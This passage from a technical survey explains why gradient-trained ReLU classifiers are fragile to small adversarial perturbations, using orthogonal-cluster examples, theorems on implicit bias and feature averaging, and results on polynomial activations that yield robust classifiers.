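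For 784-pixel images, the limit on n allows 261 training points if they are exactly orthogonal, but typically only about five if they are random. A corollary applies the limit only to points on the margin, so the dataset can contain any number of other points, but for random data most points are on the margin.

Experiments suggest that the effect extends much further. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. To get close to a KKT point, they kept increasing the step size until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. A single perturbation, much shorter than √d, changed the network's answer on every point on the margin. Its length was almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000.

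### An example with K orthogonal clusters

Suppose the data form K clusters, each so tight that it is practically a single point. The cluster centres μ_1, …, μ_K are orthogonal and have length √d. Half have label +1 and half have label −1.

A network with only two neurons and no biases can classify the positive and negative centres correctly. The first neuron has output weight +1, and its weight vector is the sum of the positive centres divided by d. The second has output weight −1, and its weight vector is the sum of the negative centres divided by d. Each weight vector is thus a multiple of one class's average. At a positive centre, the first neuron's input is 1 and the second's is 0, so the network outputs 1.

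Now move this input a distance r against the direction Σ y_j μ_j, which has length √(Kd). The first neuron's input falls by (r/2)·√(K/d), and the second's rises by the same amount. The output becomes

1 − r·√(K/d),

which reaches zero at r = √(d/K). The perturbation is only 1/√K times as long as the input.

A more robust network has one neuron per cluster, with weight vector 2μ_j/d, bias −1 and output weight y_j. At μ_1, the first neuron's input is 1 and the others' inputs are −1. To change the predicted class, a perturbation must move the input about halfway to a centre of the other class. The centres are √(2d) apart, so the perturbation must have length about √(d/2), or 71% of the input's length, however many clusters there are.

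The biases are essential for robustness. Without them, one neuron per cluster with weight vector μ_j/d also gives the right outputs, but at μ_1 every other neuron is at its switching point. A perturbation can then slightly activate all K/2 opposing neurons, and their contributions add up. The table compares the three networks for K = 100 and d = 784, where the inputs have length 28. Each network outputs ±1 at every centre.

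| Network | Shortest perturbation that changes the answer | Sum of squared weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons that average the classes | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| One neuron per cluster, no biases | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| One neuron per cluster, with biases | 19.8 | 200 |

In the last column, each neuron's input and output weights are scaled against each other to minimize the sum. This scaling does not change the network's function. The margin-maximization problem is to find the smallest such sum at a given output margin, and here the least robust network has the smallest sum. Vardi and colleagues used a similar comparison between the two networks with one neuron per point. The comparison is only a heuristic, because a KKT point need not have the smallest possible sum.

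Unlike an orthogonal perturbation, the perturbation of length 2.8 moves the input slightly closer to the other class. The input's distance from each opposing centre falls from 39.6 to 39.3, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would still assign it the same label.

How much the networks differ in robustness depends on the number of clusters. With two clusters, the network that averages them is as robust as the one that keeps them apart. With ten, the averaging network still withstands perturbations of up to 32% of the input's length.

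### Robust networks that training does not find

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* extends the 2022 theorem from training points to new inputs. The data come from K clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each example is a centre plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. At σ = 1, the noise is about as long as the centre.

A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable biases classifies almost all new examples correctly, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. But if the training set has at least K·log²d examples and gradient flow fits them all, the network converges in direction to one that is also accurate on new examples but much less robust. A perturbation along Σ y_j μ_j, with its sign chosen by the label, changes the prediction on almost all new examples. If each class has a fixed share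 of the clusters, this perturbation's length is at most a constant times √(d/K).

For instance, if σ = 1, K can grow like √d, and the perturbation then grows only like d^(1/4), both up to logarithmic factors. The robust network, by contrast, withstands perturbations proportional to √d.

The intuition comes from a linear classifier with weights Σ y_j μ_j/d. Its output on a typical example has magnitude around 1, but it is sensitive to all K centre directions at once, so its gradient has length √(K/d). The robust network is sensitive to only one centre direction near each example. The proof shows that ReLU networks of any width at KKT points behave like the linear classifier in this respect.

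The theorem allows many more training examples than the 2022 one, but its condition on the clusters is still strict:

K·(ρ + 4σ√d·log d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·log d + 1)/10,

where ρ is now the largest absolute dot product between two centres. With orthogonal centres and σ = 1, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. If the clusters are much tighter, with noise of total length about 1, the condition allows two clusters for 784 inputs, nine for 3,072 and 309 for 150,528. The theorem therefore covers many clusters only at about ImageNet size.

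### Neurons that average their clusters

Neither of these theorems determines which function the network learns, and both concern the limit of infinite training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses gradient descent over a finite number of steps. The data clusters have exactly orthogonal centres of length √d and noise with σ = 1. Training changes only the first layer's weights and biases, while the output weights are fixed, half positive and half negative.

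They proved that every weight vector approaches a multiple of the sum of its own class's centres. All neurons with positive output weights therefore learn nearly the same vector, as in the two-neuron network above. The trained network classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/K) changes its classification of almost all of them. With step size η, this holds from order 1/η steps until a time exponential in about √K.

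The proof requires the standard deviation of the initial weights to be at most of order 1/(d·K^2.5). When the number of clusters K is large, this is far below the 1/(d√2) in Corollary 6.1 of Melamed and colleagues. An initialization that makes the network robust in the orthogonal directions can therefore also lead it to the averaged solution within P.

The other assumptions are far from typical in practice. The input dimension must be at least of order K¹⁰, and the number of examples at least of order K⁷. For ten clusters (K = 10), that means 10 billion dimensions and 10 million examples if the hidden constants are 1. But Li and colleagues also observed averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, after 100 steps on 1,000 examples.

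More detailed labels can prevent this fragility. Li and colleagues proved that if the network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, each neuron learns a single cluster centre. Summing the predicted probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because some networks predict every cluster correctly and are still fragile, but gradient descent doesn't produce those networks in this setting.

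They tested the idea with ResNet-18 networks on MNIST (even against odd digits) and CIFAR-10 (two groups of five classes). Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust on the two-class task than those trained on two labels. This agrees with the theory, although the ten-label networks also received more information about each image.

### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, looked for a way to learn separate clusters from the two class labels alone. They replaced the ReLU with

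max(w·x, 0)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

where p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, this equals the ReLU's output times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that point away from its weight vector.

The power does the work of the biases in the K-cluster example. Suppose each neuron has learned one centre, all centres have length 1, and an attacker spreads a perturbation of length r evenly over s opposing centres. Each opposing neuron's input rises by r/√s, so together they contribute

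s·(r/√s)^p = r^p · s^(1 − p/2).

For p = 1, this grows like √s, which means many tiny changes add up to a large one. For p = 2, spreading makes no difference, and for larger p it weakens the attack.

The activation also affects what the neurons learn. At the start of training from small weights, the outputs are close to zero, so all examples have nearly the same loss slope. An ordinary ReLU neuron with a positive output weight is pulled equally towards every positive cluster that activates it, and so towards their average. With p = 3, each pull is multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between the neuron and the cluster, so the closest cluster pulls hardest and the neuron tends to align with it.

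In 2024, Min and Vidal proved only parts of this account. They showed that the averaging classifier fails against perturbations of about 1/√K of the centres' length, while the classifier with separate clusters and p ≥ 2 withstands perturbations of nearly 71% of that length. These results apply to the two classifiers whether or not training finds them. Their result about training covers only the early phase, with the exact centres as the only training data. In that setting, a positive neuron already close to the average of its class stays close if p = 1, but doesn't get closer if p ≥ 3.

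The claim that training ends at these two classifiers started as a conjecture. Given a small initialization, tight clusters, enough data and a wide network, it predicts the averaging classifier for p = 1 and the separate one for p from 3 up to some limit. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with 2,000 neurons ended close to the predicted classifiers. Li and colleagues have since proved the ReLU case (p = 1) in a setting where, unlike in the conjecture, the output weights are fixed.

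The other half followed a year later in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025). It studied Gaussian mixture models (GMMs), in which each cluster is a normal distribution, with orthogonal centres of length 1. Min and Vidal proved that no classifier, even one designed with full knowledge of the distribution, can withstand all perturbations of length √2/2 ≈ 0.71. Under such an attack, the error rate is at least the smaller class's share of the clusters. They also proved that for p > 2 gradient flow comes close to the classifier with separate clusters, and that the perturbation length the trained network withstands approaches √2/2 as the clusters become tighter.

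The proof uses the squared loss rather than the logistic loss, assumes equal numbers of examples per cluster, and covers only a limited period of training. It restricts the starting weights more severely, requiring them to be of order α^(8K), where α is the typical distance of an example from its centre. For α = 0.1 and K = 10 this is about 10⁻⁸⁰, whereas the simulations used 10⁻⁷.

Each cluster must also have a neuron that starts clearly closer to it than to the other clusters of its class. Random weights do not satisfy this in high dimensions, where all the cosines start at about 1/√d. For p = 3, the pull towards the closest cluster is then of order 1/d, which can be smaller than the effect of noise in the training examples. Simulations started from random weights still reached the robust classifier, but the neurons took longer to align.

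A small initialization is still needed with the new activation. In simulations with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as possible when it started from small weights, but not when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.5. Min and Vidal relate this failure to Melamed and colleagues' result, since the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. This explanation is plausible, but a large initialization can also keep neurons from aligning with clusters, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Training also failed without the division by ‖w‖^(p−1), even though removing it does not change which functions the network can represent.

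The evidence is less direct for real images. In the 2024 experiments on even and odd MNIST digits, which used standard rather than small initialization, networks with larger p were more robust. But their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

### How the assumptions compare

The theorems about weakness within P and those about orthogonal directions need quite different conditions. The table uses Theorem 5.1 for Melamed and colleagues.

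| Result | Training inputs | Training time | Starting weights | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamed and colleagues | Any number, all in P | Any finite number of steps | Random; smaller weights require longer perturbations | All points of P with an active opposing neuron |
| Vardi and colleagues | Few and nearly orthogonal | Infinite | Any, if training fits the data | Training points |
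| *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* | At least K·log²d, in clusters | Infinite | Any, if training fits the data | Almost all new examples |
| Li and colleagues | At least of order K⁷, in clusters | Finite, within limits | Random and very small | Almost all new examples |

The two cluster theorems also have upper limits on the number of examples, but the limits grow faster than any power of d. The subspace theorem has no such limit and allows any labels, but it requires a narrow network. The two infinite-time results hold for any width.

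The noise in the cluster models fills all d dimensions, so a large enough training set leaves no direction exactly orthogonal to the data. But when the training points are nearly orthogonal to each other, the same network can have both weaknesses. For example, 261 orthogonal images of 784 pixels leave 523 orthogonal directions. If half the neurons are active at a given image, Theorem 4.1 of Melamed and colleagues guarantees an orthogonal gradient of at least 0.41 after any finite training run without weight decay. These directions no longer matter in the limit of infinite training, but a perturbation within the span of the images, of length on the order of √(784/261) ≈ 1.7, still changes the network's classification of every image.
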